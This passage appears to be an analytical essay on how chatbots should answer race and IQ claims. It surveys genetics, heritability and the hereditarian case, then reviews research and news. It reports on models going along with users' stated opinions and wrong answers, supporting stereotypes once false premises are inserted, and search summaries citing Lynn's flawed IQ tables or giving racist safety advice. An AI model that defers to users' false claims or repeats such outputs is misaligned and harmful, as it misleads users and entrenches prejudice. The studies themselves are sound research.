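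Another popular argument is that if collies and pit bulls differ by nature, human races must too. Pictures of dog breeds circulate as memes, and the human biodiversity website has a category on plants and animals. The argument probably appeals to people because essentialist thinking about animals comes so easily. Breeds do differ in looks and to some extent in behaviour, partly for genetic reasons, so someone who flatly rejects the argument can seem to be denying what every dog owner knows. The comparison with people is weak because breeders decided which dogs could mate, over many generations, to get the traits they wanted, and nobody has done this to human races.

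Racial differences can seem even more obvious in sport, because anyone can watch an Olympic final and see who wins. In *White College Students’ Explanations of White and Black Athletic Performance*, Harrison, Lawrence and Bukstein (2015) asked white students an open-ended question about athletic performance, and the students explained white athleticism by talking about Black athletes. People often mean "Black people are natural athletes" as praise, so they may be puzzled when a chatbot objects. The chatbot can agree about who won and still point out that a few finalists are weak evidence about the average person. "Black" also covers both Jamaican sprinters and Kenyan distance runners, who excel at very different events. The claim deserves an answer partly because someone who accepts that races are born with different athletic gifts may see no reason to doubt that they are born with different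 mental abilities too.

Claims that the truth about race is being suppressed are probably the hardest to answer. The human biodiversity movement treats racial differences in behaviour as obvious facts that left-wing academics hide. Believers therefore expect respectable sources to deny these differences, and a chatbot's denial or refusal matches that expectation. They can dismiss contrary evidence in the same way. In 1972 the geneticist Richard Lewontin reported that most human genetic variation lies within populations rather than between them. *The apportionment of citations* describes a tweet that called Lewontin's paper a landmark in the construction of "anti-racist dogma". Renaud Camus, the French writer who coined the term "great replacement", shared the tweet approvingly.

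Calling these communities "ignorant", "racist" or "pseudoscientific" doesn't work well either. Panofsky and colleagues point out that they know too much genetics for the first label to fit, treat the second as irrelevant to scientific questions, and publish in mainstream journals just often enough to resist the third. They also warn that the supply of claims is nearly endless and that engaging with a claim can make it look legitimate. The second worry seems weaker for a chatbot in a private conversation than for a scientist speaking in public, because there is no audience and the user already takes the claim seriously enough to ask about it.

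## What does the evidence say about inborn differences between groups?

The user who wrote that some races are "just born smarter" is making a claim about genes. Geneticists have studied how genes vary around the world for more than fifty years, and their findings contradict the idea that each race has its own inner nature. They are less informative about the gap in test scores, so a chatbot that cites them carelessly can lose the argument to a well-informed user.

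### How genetic variation is distributed

The best-known result comes from *The Apportionment of Human Diversity* (Lewontin, 1972). Lewontin took published data on 17 blood groups and other proteins, sorted the populations into seven conventional races, and calculated how much of the diversity lay within populations, between populations of the same race, and between races.

On average, 85.4% of human genetic diversity was within single populations, 8.3% was between populations of the same race, and 6.3% was between races. So if every population but one disappeared, humanity would keep about 85% of its diversity at a typical place in the genome.

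Thirty years later, Rosenberg, Pritchard, Weber and colleagues (2002), in *Genetic structure of human populations*, examined 377 sites in the DNA of 1,056 people from 52 populations. They found that 93 to 95% of the genetic variation was within populations and 3 to 5% was between major groups. Other studies have put the share within populations between 80% and 95%. Estimates of the share between races vary more because they depend on how researchers assign people to races, and one later team's estimate was nearly twice Lewontin's.

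Skin colour is an exception. Novembre cites an estimate that 91% of its variation lies between populations. So the trait that people use most to sort each other into races is a poor guide to the rest of the genome.

Human populations are similar because they separated recently and kept mixing. Modern humans arose in Africa about 300,000 years ago and spread across much of the rest of the world within the past 100,000, according to the National Academies' *Using Population Descriptors in Genetics and Genomics Research* (2023). Two human genomes differ at about one site in 1,000, while two chimpanzee genomes differ at about three. Most of the variants that differ between two people occur all over the world. *A variant-centric perspective on geographic patterns of human allele frequency variation* (2020) presents pairs of people in which these widespread variants made up 54% to 76% of the total.

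The frequency of a genetic variant usually changes gradually with geographic distance. It changes slightly faster across oceans and mountains, but the National Academies committee found that these barriers don't correspond to racial groupings. The committee advised geneticists not to use race as a stand-in for genetic variation. According to the National Academies summary, it also advised them to avoid treating groups as uniform, sharply separate, ranked or unchanging, which is close to a description of psychological essentialism.

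### Why geneticists can still infer ancestry

Lewontin concluded that racial classification had "virtually no genetic or taxonomic significance". Researchers can still work out a person's origins from their DNA, though many readers took him to mean that they couldn't. The statistician A. W. F. Edwards used two imaginary populations to explain why they can in *Human genetic diversity* (2003).

In Edwards's example, 30% of the first population and 70% of the second carry a variant he calls "plus" at one site in the genome. At that site, 84% of the variation is within the populations, almost exactly Lewontin's figure. If you guess someone's population from this site alone, you will be wrong 30% of the time. With 100 such sites, people in the first population carry 30 pluses on average and people in the second carry 70, with a standard deviation of about 4.6 in each. Hardly anyone has a count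 near 50, so you can classify people almost perfectly by counting pluses, even though 84% of the variation at every site is still within the populations.

Rosenberg's team showed the same thing with real people. Without using information about where anyone came from, they found six main genetic clusters, five of which matched major geographic regions.

These clusters don't support the old racial categories, because the number of clusters depends on how finely the analysis divides people. Shen and Feldman (2022), in *Diversity and its causes*, describe a study that divided 2,039 British people into 17 genetic subgroups, and they remark that nobody would say Britain has 17 races. The familiar racial labels also match genetic distances poorly. An essay in Nautilus reports that the Hadza of Tanzania and the Fulani of West Africa are further apart genetically than Europeans and East Asians, although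 most Americans would call both African groups Black.

Neither Lewontin's result nor Edwards's settles the question about intelligence. Chatbots and people often reply to claims about race and IQ by saying that there is more variation within groups than between them. This is true of IQ scores, as hereditarians know. If two groups of equal size differ by 15 points, or one standard deviation, 80% of the variation in scores is within the groups. The reply refutes the claim that nearly everyone in one race outscores nearly everyone in another, but it doesn't show that the averages are equal or explain any difference between them.

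Many small genetic differences can add up to a clear difference in ancestry without adding up to a clear difference in ability, though a user might make the opposite mistake and infer the second from the first. Edwards's example happens to show why. He next supposed that plus and minus were swapped at random at each site. A computer could still sort people into the two populations, but the expected number of pluses was now the same in both. A trait that depends on many genes behaves like the number of pluses. Some of the variants that raise it will be more common in one population and some in the other, so the differences largely cancel out. Chance usually leaves some gap, but in Edwards's example it would typically be about a tenth of the gap before the swap, and it could favour either population.

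Natural selection can prevent this cancelling, as it did with skin colour by favouring different variants in different climates. The claim that intelligence followed the same pattern needs evidence.

### What heritability measures

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population at one time, that is associated with genetic differences between its members. If the heritability of height is 0.8, then 80% of the variation in height among people in that population is associated with genetic differences. It doesn't mean that genes supplied 80% of each person's height. A trait can have low heritability even when genes produce it. For example, genes are the reason people have ten fingers, but most people with fewer lost them in accidents, so the heritability of finger number is low.

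Published estimates of the heritability of IQ mostly fall between 50% and 80%. Estimates for years of education range from 17% to over 40%, depending on the method and sample, according to *Lottery, luck, or legacy* (2022). Shen and Feldman point out that such estimates can be too high because people tend to have children with partners who resemble them, samples can mix populations with different histories, and parents pass on habits as well as genes.

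Lewontin gave an example in 1970 to show why heritability within groups doesn't explain a gap between them. Someone plants two handfuls of seed from the same genetically varied sack, one in rich soil and the other in poor soil, and treats all the plants within each plot alike. Within each plot, every difference in height comes from genes, so heritability is 100%. The plants in the rich soil are taller on average, and that gap comes entirely from the soil.

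The reverse can also happen. If two inbred strains, each with no genetic variation, grow in the same uneven soil, heritability within each strain is zero. But if one strain is taller on average, the cause is entirely genetic. A user who says "IQ is heritable, so the racial gap must be genetic" is therefore making a logical error, however heritable IQ is.

### The hereditarian case

Lewontin's plant example doesn't refute Arthur Jensen, although many people think it does. Jensen (1972) himself wrote that high heritability within each of two populations does not by itself prove that the gap between them is partly genetic. Sesardic (2000), in *Philosophy of Science that Ignores Science*, complains that philosophers kept attributing the opposite view to Jensen, and adds that James Flynn, one of Jensen's leading opponents, had already corrected the misreading in 1980.

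Rushton and Jensen (2005), in *Thirty Years of Research on Race Differences in Cognitive Ability*, state the hereditarian position more fully. They put the average IQ gap between Black and White Americans at 1.1 standard deviations and propose that about half of it is genetic. They argue that the gap would shrink but not disappear if everyone received the same treatment. They also say that group averages do not describe every individual, and that 15 to 20% of Black Americans score above the White median.

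In *The Bell Curve*, Charles Murray and Richard Herrnstein thought it very likely that both genes and environment contributed to the gap, but they didn't say how much each did. Block recounts in *How heritability misleads about race* that Murray later complained about critics who read the book as saying that the gap was mostly genetic. Block nevertheless regards the book as arguing for the genetic inferiority of Black Americans.

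Jensen first argued that IQ is highly heritable within each group, and that this limits how much of the difference between groups the environment can explain. He then argued that, given this limit, none of the proposed environmental explanations was plausible.

The first step is a short calculation. Suppose the heritability of IQ is 0.8, so that environmental differences account for 0.2 of the variance. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so improving someone's environment by one standard deviation raises their IQ by √0.2, or about 0.45, standard deviations, which is nearly 7 points. For the environment alone to produce a 15-point gap, which is one standard deviation of IQ, the average environments of the two groups would have to differ by 1/0.45, or about 2.2, environmental standard deviations. Only about 1% of White Americans would then have an environment as bad for IQ as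 the average Black American's.

Hereditarians find this hard to believe. Black and White Americans differ in income and schooling, but their circumstances overlap much more than the calculation implies. The calculation would miss a factor that lowered every Black person's score equally, because such a factor would add nothing to the variation within either group. Hereditarians reply that nobody has identified one.

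For the second step, hereditarians offer evidence such as the test scores of three-year-olds. Rushton and Jensen cite a sample in which Black and White children of that age differed by one standard deviation even when matched on sex, birth order and mother's education. Hereditarians also rely on adoption studies. *Racial IQ Differences among Transracial Adoptees*, which disputes their interpretation, says they give most weight to a Minnesota study because it was the largest and retested the children later. In both rounds of testing, adoptees with two White birth parents scored higher on average than those with one Black and one White birth parent.

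### Replies from psychology

The calculation depends heavily on the heritability estimate. If heritability is 0.6, as *The Bell Curve* assumed for White Americans, the environments need to differ by 1.6 standard deviations. If it is 0.5, they need to differ by 1.4, and about 8% of White Americans would have an environment as bad as the Black average. That is still a big difference, but it seems much less absurd for a country that had legal segregation within living memory.

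A more serious objection comes from rising test scores. In many countries, average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, which psychologists call the Flynn effect. Dutch conscripts gained about 20 points between 1952 and 1982. With a heritability of 0.8, Jensen's calculation implies that the average Dutch environment improved by about three standard deviations in those thirty years, so that hardly anyone in 1952 had as good an environment as the average person in 1982. This would seem impossible too, yet the scores rose, and a nation's genes can't change nearly enough in one generation to explain it. So the calculation can wrongly rule out an environmental cause.

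In 2001, Flynn and the economist William Dickens proposed an explanation of how high heritability can hide powerful environmental effects. In their basketball example, a boy who is slightly taller than his classmates enjoys the game a bit more, so he practises, joins a team and gets a good coach. He ends up much better than his classmates, and because his height started the process, a heritability study will count the effects of practice and coaching as genetic. Children who find reading slightly easier may likewise read more and get more encouragement. The same process can amplify a modest change from outside, especially when the change also affects a person's friends and classmates.

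This model shows that a large environmental gap is possible, but it doesn't identify the causes of this one. Rushton and other hereditarians have argued that the rise in scores, unlike the gap between Black and White Americans, is mostly not a rise in general ability. They may be right that the two differ in kind, but the calculation still fails because it was about IQ scores, not general ability.

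The racial gap in IQ scores may have narrowed. In 2006, Dickens and Flynn drew on the samples publishers use to standardise IQ tests and estimated that Black Americans had gained four to seven points on White Americans since 1972. Rushton and Jensen disputed the estimate, partly because of which tests it included. If the estimate is roughly right, at least a quarter of a 15-point gap closed within a generation.

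The adoption evidence is also weaker than it looks, because adoption changes a child's home but not the pregnancy, the months before adoption or how strangers treat the child. In the Minnesota Transracial Adoption Study, the children with two Black birth parents were also adopted later than the other children, so their scores may partly reflect worse conditions before adoption.

### Replies from genetics

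Researchers can now look for the relevant genes directly, but *Genes, culture, and scientific racism* (2024) reports that they have found none with a large effect on intelligence that differs in frequency between races. Even the variants most strongly linked to IQ explain a tiny fraction of the variation in IQ (0.16% in the case the paper cites). If intelligence depends on a great many variants with tiny effects, chance alone is unlikely to have pushed most of them in the same direction in one race.

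Some hereditarians have instead compared populations' average polygenic scores, which add up the effects of many such variants. There are several reasons to doubt that a higher average score for education means a population has better genes for education.

One problem is population stratification. In a study of chopstick use in San Francisco, any genetic variant more common in people of East Asian ancestry would appear to be linked to using chopsticks, even if it had no effect on dexterity. Studies of education can produce the same error when people with different ancestry also grow up in different circumstances. Researchers correct for this statistically, but small remaining errors at thousands of genetic sites can add up to a large error in a population's estimated average.

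Another limitation of polygenic scores is that most come from studies of people with European ancestry and predict traits less well in other populations. Comparing average scores between populations can also mislead. *Celebrating 50 years since Lewontin’s apportionment of human diversity* (Edge, Ramachandran and Rosenberg, 2022) describes simulations by Yair and Coop in which natural selection favoured the same value of a trait in every population. The populations stayed more alike in the trait than they would have by chance alone, but their average polygenic scores could appear further apart.

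For reasons like these, *The Bell Curve Revisited* (2016), which used polygenic scores to test some of Herrnstein and Murray's claims, left out the ones about race. More diverse samples would help, but in *Polygenic risk, population structure and ongoing difficulties with race in human genetics* (2022), Kaplan and Fullerton doubt that such samples would make the scores useful for explaining racial gaps in health unless researchers also paid close attention to social conditions. The same caution seems reasonable for racial gaps in education.

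In 2021 the geneticist Kevin Bird tested the hereditarian argument using African and European samples from a public collection of genomes. Earlier papers had claimed that polygenic scores showed natural selection for higher ability in Europeans. The sign of selection disappeared when Bird recalculated the scores with estimates from studies within families, which largely avoid stratification because siblings have the same ancestors. Bird also calculated how large a gap to expect if the populations had drifted apart by chance. The result was well below what hereditarians propose, even on assumptions that favoured them.

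This doesn't prove that the genetic contribution is exactly zero, and perhaps no study could. Novembre reports that many population geneticists expect any inborn differences in behavioural traits to be negligible next to known environmental influences, while others think some kind of difference probably exists. But even if such differences exist, nobody knows which populations they would favour on which traits. The hereditarian hypothesis is about a specific gap in a specific direction, and there is no good evidence for it. An American Psychological Association task force said in 1996 that nothing supported a genetic explanation of the gap. *Confronting Scientific Racism in Psychology* (Bird, Jackson and Winston, 2024) describes a strong scientific consensus against the claim that evolved differences between races explain differences in cognitive ability.

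A chatbot can therefore tell the user that the gap in average scores is real, that environments can produce gaps of that size, and that researchers have looked for a genetic cause and not found one. It shouldn't say that scientists have proved all populations genetically identical in every mental trait, which would overstate the evidence. But it doesn't have to present the two sides as evenly matched.

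### The national IQ tables

Some users will compare countries instead of races, usually with numbers from Richard Lynn's tables. Rushton and Jensen used these tables to put the average IQ in sub-Saharan Africa at 70, and they describe some of the studies behind such figures. In Kenya, researchers gave a puzzle test called the Coloured Progressive Matrices to 85 children aged 12 to 15. The children's average score was at roughly the second percentile for American 13-year-olds, which Rushton and Jensen convert to an IQ of 70. The Nigerian data came from 375 children in a study of how schooling affects mental development.

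Eighty-five children can't represent Kenya, and the Nigerian study examined the effects of schooling rather than the country's average score. Children who have rarely held a pencil or seen a printed puzzle may also do badly for reasons that have little to do with how well they think. Converting their scores to American norms assumes that the test measures the same thing in them as in American children, which a critic would dispute.

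Lynn's selection of studies is also a problem. The statistician Jelte Wicherts and two colleagues reviewed the African data in 2010 and could not reproduce Lynn's low figures. They found his selection "unsystematic" and too vague to repeat, as Retraction Watch reports in *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of ‘fundamentally flawed’ database*. Their own estimate was about 80. Lynn's colleague David Becker has since revised the database and dealt with some of the problems, but Wicherts says many of the original flaws remain. The researcher Rebecca Sear is trying to stop its use, and worries that journal editors outside psychology don't know about its faults.

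Even an accurate table would not show that a difference is inborn. If scores rise by three points a decade, a Western country in the 1950s or 1960s would have averaged about 80 on today's norms. Nobody thinks people in those countries were born less intelligent then.

### How much two groups overlap

Users also make essentialist claims about the sexes. On tests of mentally rotating shapes, men outscore women on average by roughly half a standard deviation. Psychologists write this as d = 0.5, where d is an effect size, the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations. A difference of this kind may be of little use in predicting an individual's score.

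If both groups' scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, the overlap is the area under both curves. It equals 2Φ(−d/2), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. With d = 0.5, this is 2 × Φ(−0.25), or 2 × 0.40, so the curves overlap by about 80%. About 31% of women score above the average man. If you pick a man and a woman at random, the man will have the higher score about 64% of the time, which is not much above the 50% expected if the groups had the same average.

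The difference matters more at the extremes. About 2.3% of women score at least two standard deviations above the female average, compared with 6.7% of men, a ratio of nearly three to one. So a user who has noticed that men dominate the highest scores on such a test may be right, but may still be wrong to expect a high score from a particular man or a low score from a particular woman. An employer who needs someone good at rotating shapes would do better to test applicants than to judge them by sex.

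These figures don't show what causes the difference. The same calculation applies to the message about race. With a gap of one standard deviation, the two groups' curves still overlap by about 62%, and about 16% of the lower-scoring group score above the other group's average.

### When a correction goes too far

In trying to reject racism, a model may deny facts, such as the existence of a racial gap in test scores. Rushton and Jensen cite a review that found a gap among 2.4 million people who took the SAT, the American college admission test. Researchers who attribute the gap to environment, such as Flynn, also accept that it exists. A user who looks up the data will find it within minutes, and may then distrust the model's sounder arguments.

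Replying that "the tests are just biased" is only slightly safer. The American Psychological Association's task force found that IQ tests did not seem to be biased against African Americans as predictors of future performance. A test can predict someone's grades accurately and still reflect the bad schools they went to, so a chatbot can accept this finding without conceding anything about genes.

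A heritable trait can still change, and people who deny that IQ is heritable at all often miss this. The biologist Jerry Coyne points out in a blog post, *How much variation in human behavior is due to variation in our genes?* (2021), that height is highly heritable, yet food and growth hormones affect it. Rushton and Jensen themselves give the example of phenylketonuria, a genetic disorder that causes severe intellectual disability unless the child starts a special diet early. In *Genetics of cognitive performance, education and learning*, Visscher (2022) calls the evidence that genes contribute to differences in ability between individuals "overwhelming". A chatbot can say so, because this evidence doesn't explain the gap between races.

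People also exaggerate Lewontin's result. Edwards quotes a *New Scientist* article that claimed "you can't predict someone's race by their genes", which was already wrong. Another common claim is that two individuals from different races are often more alike genetically than two from the same race. Novembre cites research by Witherspoon and others that found this about 20% of the time when comparing only 100 sites in the genome. With many thousands of sites, and populations from distant parts of the world, it never happened. In *Note and correction on the “Lewontin fallacy”* (2020), Coyne, who was Lewontin's doctoral student, criticises a similar statement by the writer Angela Saini. He says that, across the whole genome, few South Indians are closer to a white Canadian than to another South Asian.

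The most harmful exaggeration is probably the claim that ancestry has nothing to do with disease. Sickle cell disease is more common in people whose ancestors lived where malaria was widespread, including parts of Africa, India and the Mediterranean. Patients who need a bone marrow transplant are most likely to find a close match among people with similar ancestry, as Edge and colleagues note. Rosenberg's team concluded that asking people about their ancestry can help assess their risk of disease. A chatbot could harm a user with a family history of sickle cell disease by telling them that such risks are a racist myth.

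But these risks follow ancestry more closely than race. The sickle cell variant is found in some Greeks and is rare in parts of southern Africa. A doctor who thinks of sickle cell as a "Black disease" may miss it in a Greek patient, which is one reason many countries test every newborn for it. The chatbot can say that the risk is real and that "Black" is a crude way to describe who has it.

People sometimes go further and argue that everyone deserves equal rights because all humans are genetically almost the same. Edwards called it a dangerous mistake to base moral equality on biological similarity, because any difference someone discovers then becomes an argument for inequality. Some differences are real. For example, a variant of the Duffy gene that protects against one kind of malaria is nearly universal in much of sub-Saharan Africa and rare in most other places. Someone who supports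 equal rights only because they believe no such differences exist could lose their reason by learning about this one.

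## When do models agree with essentialist claims, and what does agreement do to the user?

When models agree with essentialist claims, they usually do so in subtle ways. A model may accept a stereotype halfway through a long conversation, go along with a false statement the user has slipped in, or repeat a number from a bad source. A current chatbot will probably not answer the message about race and IQ with "Yes, some races are born smarter". Researchers have mostly measured agreement with stereotypes, opinions and wrong exam answers, so the rates they report are only a rough guide to how often models agree with essentialist claims.

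### Stereotypes in longer conversations

In *DyMT-ESB*, Hida, Kaneko and colleagues (2026) tested models in conversations based on 240 stereotypes, such as "Women are emotional", divided equally among age, appearance, disability, gender, race and religion. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the user's messages. It was given the stereotype and instructed to ask related questions without stating it outright. The model under test received only the conversation. GPT-4o-mini then classified each reply by whether it supported the stereotype, either openly or by treating it as normal or justified. A reply that mentioned the stereotype to reject it did not count as support.

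For comparison, the researchers also asked each model about the stereotypes directly in a single message. They also ran an older test, FairMT-Bench, which uses scripted user messages. In one part, the early user messages include false information that fits a stereotype, and the last message tests whether the model has accepted it. The table gives the results for three small models that anyone can download.

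| Model | Supported the stereotype when asked directly | Supported it at least once in five replies | Supported it after the user inserted false information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 3% | 20% | 84% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13% | 18% | 89% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 4% | 19% | 91% |

Hida and colleagues conclude that single questions can underestimate bias. They can underestimate how often a whole conversation contains bias, but five replies also give a model five chances to produce a biased one. If each Llama reply had an independent 4.2% chance of supporting a stereotype, about 19% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one such reply, which is what the researchers found. The same calculation gives 16% for Gemma, slightly below the observed figure, and 50% for Qwen, far above it. The share of biased replies also didn't rise steadily from turn to turn, and models often dropped a stereotype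 soon after supporting it. A long conversation may therefore just give the user more chances to see a biased reply, as there is little sign that it makes a model more likely to give one. When the researchers extended the conversations to ten turns, another 8% to 11% of them contained their first biased reply. The increase was largest for religion, at 13 percentage points, and was 9 points for race.

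Llama's replies also depended on how the simulated user, GPT-4o-mini, asked its questions. Llama supported the stereotype in 26% of conversations when GPT-4o-mini was told to probe indirectly with socially plausible questions, but in only 12% when it was told to ask neutral ones. A separate safety filter let some of the biased replies through, perhaps because the messages contained nothing openly hateful.

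Inserting false information had by far the largest effect. The other three models in the study supported stereotypes at most about 4% of the time when asked directly, but with false information inserted, the rate rose to 38% for Phi-4, 95% for Olmo3-7B and 98% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. This condition is most like the message about race and IQ, because "the IQ data prove it" presents a false inference as an established fact. But the messages were scripted and didn't adapt to the model's replies, so a real conversation might go differently. All six models are also small and much weaker than the best ones of late 2026.

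These rates measure agreement with stereotypes. A model that agrees with "Women are emotional" hasn't necessarily agreed that women are born that way, and the researchers did not ask the models to explain the trait.

### Opinions in six languages

Most research on sycophancy uses English. In *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026), Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad gave three models 353 opinions from tweets about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism. Each message attributed the opinion to a friend of the user and asked whether the model agreed, disagreed or was neutral. The researchers sent each message in English, Arabic, Chinese, French, Spanish and Portuguese.

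In English, Claude 3.5 Haiku agreed with 3% of the opinions, Gemini 1.5 Flash with 11% and GPT-4o mini with 18%. In Arabic, the figures were 21%, 36% and 45%. Gemini agreed with 43% of the opinions in French but only 2% in Portuguese. The researchers suggest that companies' measures against sycophancy work better in English and other languages with plenty of training data. That may explain the Arabic results, but not Gemini's gap between French and Portuguese.

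A model that agrees that the climate is warming may simply be right, so agreement isn't always sycophancy. A clearer sign of sycophancy would be a model that agreed with two users who held opposite opinions. But the friend's opinion was the same in every language, so at least some of these models' verdicts depended on something other than the opinion's merits. A user who makes a claim about race in Arabic may get a different answer from one who makes it in English, though this study didn't include claims about race.

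Aldahlawi and colleagues also compared their English results with a 2024 study that used the same opinions. Older models such as GPT-3.5 often agreed with those opinions, while the newer models agreed much less. Across the six languages, GPT-4o mini and Claude were neutral about three-quarters of the time. Neutrality is reasonable when the user states an opinion about abortion, but it would be a poor response to a false claim about genetics.

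### Why a stated opinion sways a model

There is good evidence that training on people's ratings rewards sycophancy. This is the usual explanation, but a simple experiment suggests that such training isn't the only cause.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven models multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects. Before each question, they added a sentence in which the user suggested a wrong answer, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models chose the user's wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. Guessing among the four options would have matched the user 25% of the time.

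The models agreed almost equally with users who claimed to be beginners and users who claimed to be professors, but they agreed more with "I believe" than with "They believe". The opinions in the six-language study were presented as a friend's, so users who state the same views as their own might get more agreement than those results suggest.

The researchers also looked at how the opinion took effect inside the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each working on the previous layer's output. For each layer, the researchers calculated which answer the model would give if it stopped there. In Llama 3.1, neither answer was clearly ahead in the first ten layers. The correct answer pulled ahead between about layers 16 and 19 when the user gave no opinion, but when the user gave one, the user's answer gained ground instead and the correct answer never built up a strong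 lead. Replacing the internal activity at these layers with activity from another run reduced sycophancy, which is evidence that the shift in these layers helps cause the wrong answer.

Wang and colleagues describe this as the user's opinion overriding what the model has learned. That fits Llama, but probably not all seven models. Two of them, Pythia and OPT, are older models that do little better than chance on these exams, so they had little knowledge to override and may have copied the letter from the prompt. Their developers also hadn't trained them on human ratings. Text that begins "I believe the right answer is B" often continues as if B were right, and a model trained only to predict text could learn this pattern without anyone rewarding it for agreeing.

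All seven models were small by current standards, with around seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). Newer and larger models seem to do better, but unevenly. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 969 opening messages, some of them real messages to ChatGPT and the rest rewritten from real ones. It checked for nine kinds of undesirable behaviour, including deference, which it defines as going along with users' claims and beliefs even when these are wrong or questionable.

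Models differed more in deference than in any of the other eight behaviours. Their rates varied by more than 50 percentage points, and Claude-Opus-5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, had the lowest. Huang and colleagues take this spread as a sign that developers can reduce deference by training against it. A model's overall score is a poor guide to its deference because the score also covers behaviours such as inventing a personal life. Grok-4.7 had the best overall score, with violations in 13.8% of checks compared with 28.6% for Claude-Opus-5.5, yet it deferred to users more. Deference and flattery were only moderately correlated across models, so a company could stop its chatbot from praising users and still leave it too willing to accept their claims.

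Most of the messages are casual talk about subjects such as personal development, hobbies and spirituality, not claims about human groups. The researchers chose messages that had led older models to misbehave, so the rates are probably higher than in everyday use. Deference is also hard to judge. The model that scored the replies agreed with human annotators 70% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 80% of the time.

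### When the claim comes from a source

A model can also give a racist claim to someone who has expressed no opinion. In 2024 Patrik Hermansson, a researcher at the British anti-racism group Hope Not Hate, was investigating the race science movement and searched Google for the average IQs of different countries. *Wired* reported this in an article that EAIS (2024) reposted as *Google, Microsoft, and Perplexity Are Promoting Scientific Racism in Search Results*. Google's AI Overview, a summary written by its model, gave average IQs of 80 for Pakistan, 75.2 for Kenya and 45.07 for Sierra Leone. Hermansson recognised the numbers as Richard Lynn's, according to Mind Matters. Microsoft's Copilot and the AI search engine Perplexity used the same source.

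An average of 45 would mean that the typical person in Sierra Leone had a serious intellectual disability, which should have been a sign that something was wrong with the data. The two decimal places make the number look carefully measured. The number gives no cause, so it isn't an essentialist claim, but a user might then offer this kind of "IQ data" as proof of one.

Google told *Wired* that these Overviews had violated its policies and that it had removed them. It also said that AI Overviews are meant to link to high-quality content, and Grimes reports that it repeated this to *Scientific American*. Such content is hard to find for this kind of search, because a careful researcher with no representative data won't publish an average IQ for Sierra Leone. Lynn did, so a search engine looking for a number will tend to find his. A better answer would have been that no reliable figure exists.

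In August 2026, Google's AI Overviews gave safety warnings to people who searched about being alone with a member of certain groups. A Reddit user noticed the warnings, and Tangermann and Christian (2026) confirmed them for Futurism, a technology news site, in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist “Advice” About Being Alone With Certain Groups*. When they searched for "I'm alone with an African", the Overview advised them to lock the door and call emergency services if they felt unsafe, though it added that being alone with someone is only a concern if you feel threatened. They got similar advice about an Indian. For a Brit, the Overview suggested offering tea and remarking on the weather, according to Shopifreaks' *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026).

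In *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query* (2026), the search researcher Bhaskar Mitra reports getting a harmful answer about a Muslim but not about a Christian or a Hindu, though other people reported harmful answers about other religions. Mitra thinks the results almost certainly vary with the user's location and the time of the search, and that Google may also be sampling at random from the model's possible answers. This variation makes such failures hard to audit, because a tester who gets a harmless answer can't conclude that everyone else does.

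Google told Futurism that the results "aren't what they should be" and that it was working on improvements. It also pointed to the word "alone" in the searches. That word may explain why the model wrote about safety, but not why the advice depended on nationality, because the search about a Brit also contained it. A few days later, *Google corrige busca com IA após respostas associarem muçulmanos e nacionalidades* (Fraga, 2026) reported that Google had corrected the answers.

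The problem extended beyond one English phrase. On 23 August a French comedian, Alicia C'est Tout, found a racist bias in Google's AI summaries. Saliou (2026), in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude*, repeated and extended the experiment, and reported racist biases in models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic when the questions concerned Algerians or "gitans", a French word for some Roma people. By 27 August the accusations had spread widely in the French media, and Euronews put the contrast in its headline, *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (2026).

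None of these users had said that Africans or Algerians are dangerous, so this was not sycophancy, and training a model to resist users' opinions would not prevent it. The advice treats nationality as a reason for fear without mentioning anyone's inborn nature, but a reader who already thinks in essentialist terms can easily assume that inborn nature is the cause of the danger.

Google has also blamed the websites that its summaries draw on. It did so in July 2026, after people noticed that its Overviews responded differently when asked whether it is OK to want only a white doctor and whether it is OK to want only a black one (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response*, 2026). Bad sources probably explain some of these answers, including the IQ figures. But Google decides which pages its model summarises, and many readers will never open them.

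Grokipedia, an online encyclopaedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, raises a more lasting concern because its model-written articles stay online, where people and other models can cite them, whereas an Overview disappears when Google removes it. *The Guardian* analysed Grokipedia in November 2025 and found entries that promoted white nationalist arguments and the revival of ideas from scientific racism. Researchers at Cornell counted 42 citations of Stormfront, the white nationalist forum, on the site.

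### What agreement does to the user's beliefs

A chatbot that agrees with people can make their views more extreme. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) summarises experiments by Rathje and others (2025). After brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot, participants held more extreme attitudes, were more certain of them, and rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. They also considered the sycophantic replies better and were more willing to use such a chatbot again, so a company that follows its users' preferences has a reason to keep it agreeable. Cheng and others found that, in personal conflicts, people who had talked to a sycophantic model were more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make up. These people also rated the model as less biased.

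Batista and Griffiths show that an agreeable chatbot can mislead even a perfectly rational user. Suppose a user thinks an inborn cause and an environmental cause of an IQ gap between two groups are equally likely, and tells a chatbot that they suspect the inborn one. The chatbot replies with a finding that is twice as likely to turn up if the cause is inborn as if it is environmental. A rational user who takes this as a fair sample of the evidence should now consider the inborn cause twice as likely as the other. After five independent findings of this kind, the odds are 32 to 1, and the user is 97% sure. But if the chatbot was looking for findings that fit the user's suspicion, it could have found five whichever cause was real, so the user has learned nothing about the cause and should still be at 50%.

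In the general version, the user starts with some data d₀ and gives each hypothesis h a probability p(h | d₀). They pick a hypothesis h* according to these probabilities and tell the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would reply with new data from the real world, and over many replies the user would approach the truth. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws its data from p(d | h*), the distribution one would expect if h* were true. Averaged over many users, the probability of each hypothesis after the reply is still p(h | d₀). Each user gets evidence for their own hypothesis, right or wrong, so each becomes more confident, but as a group they get no closer to the truth.

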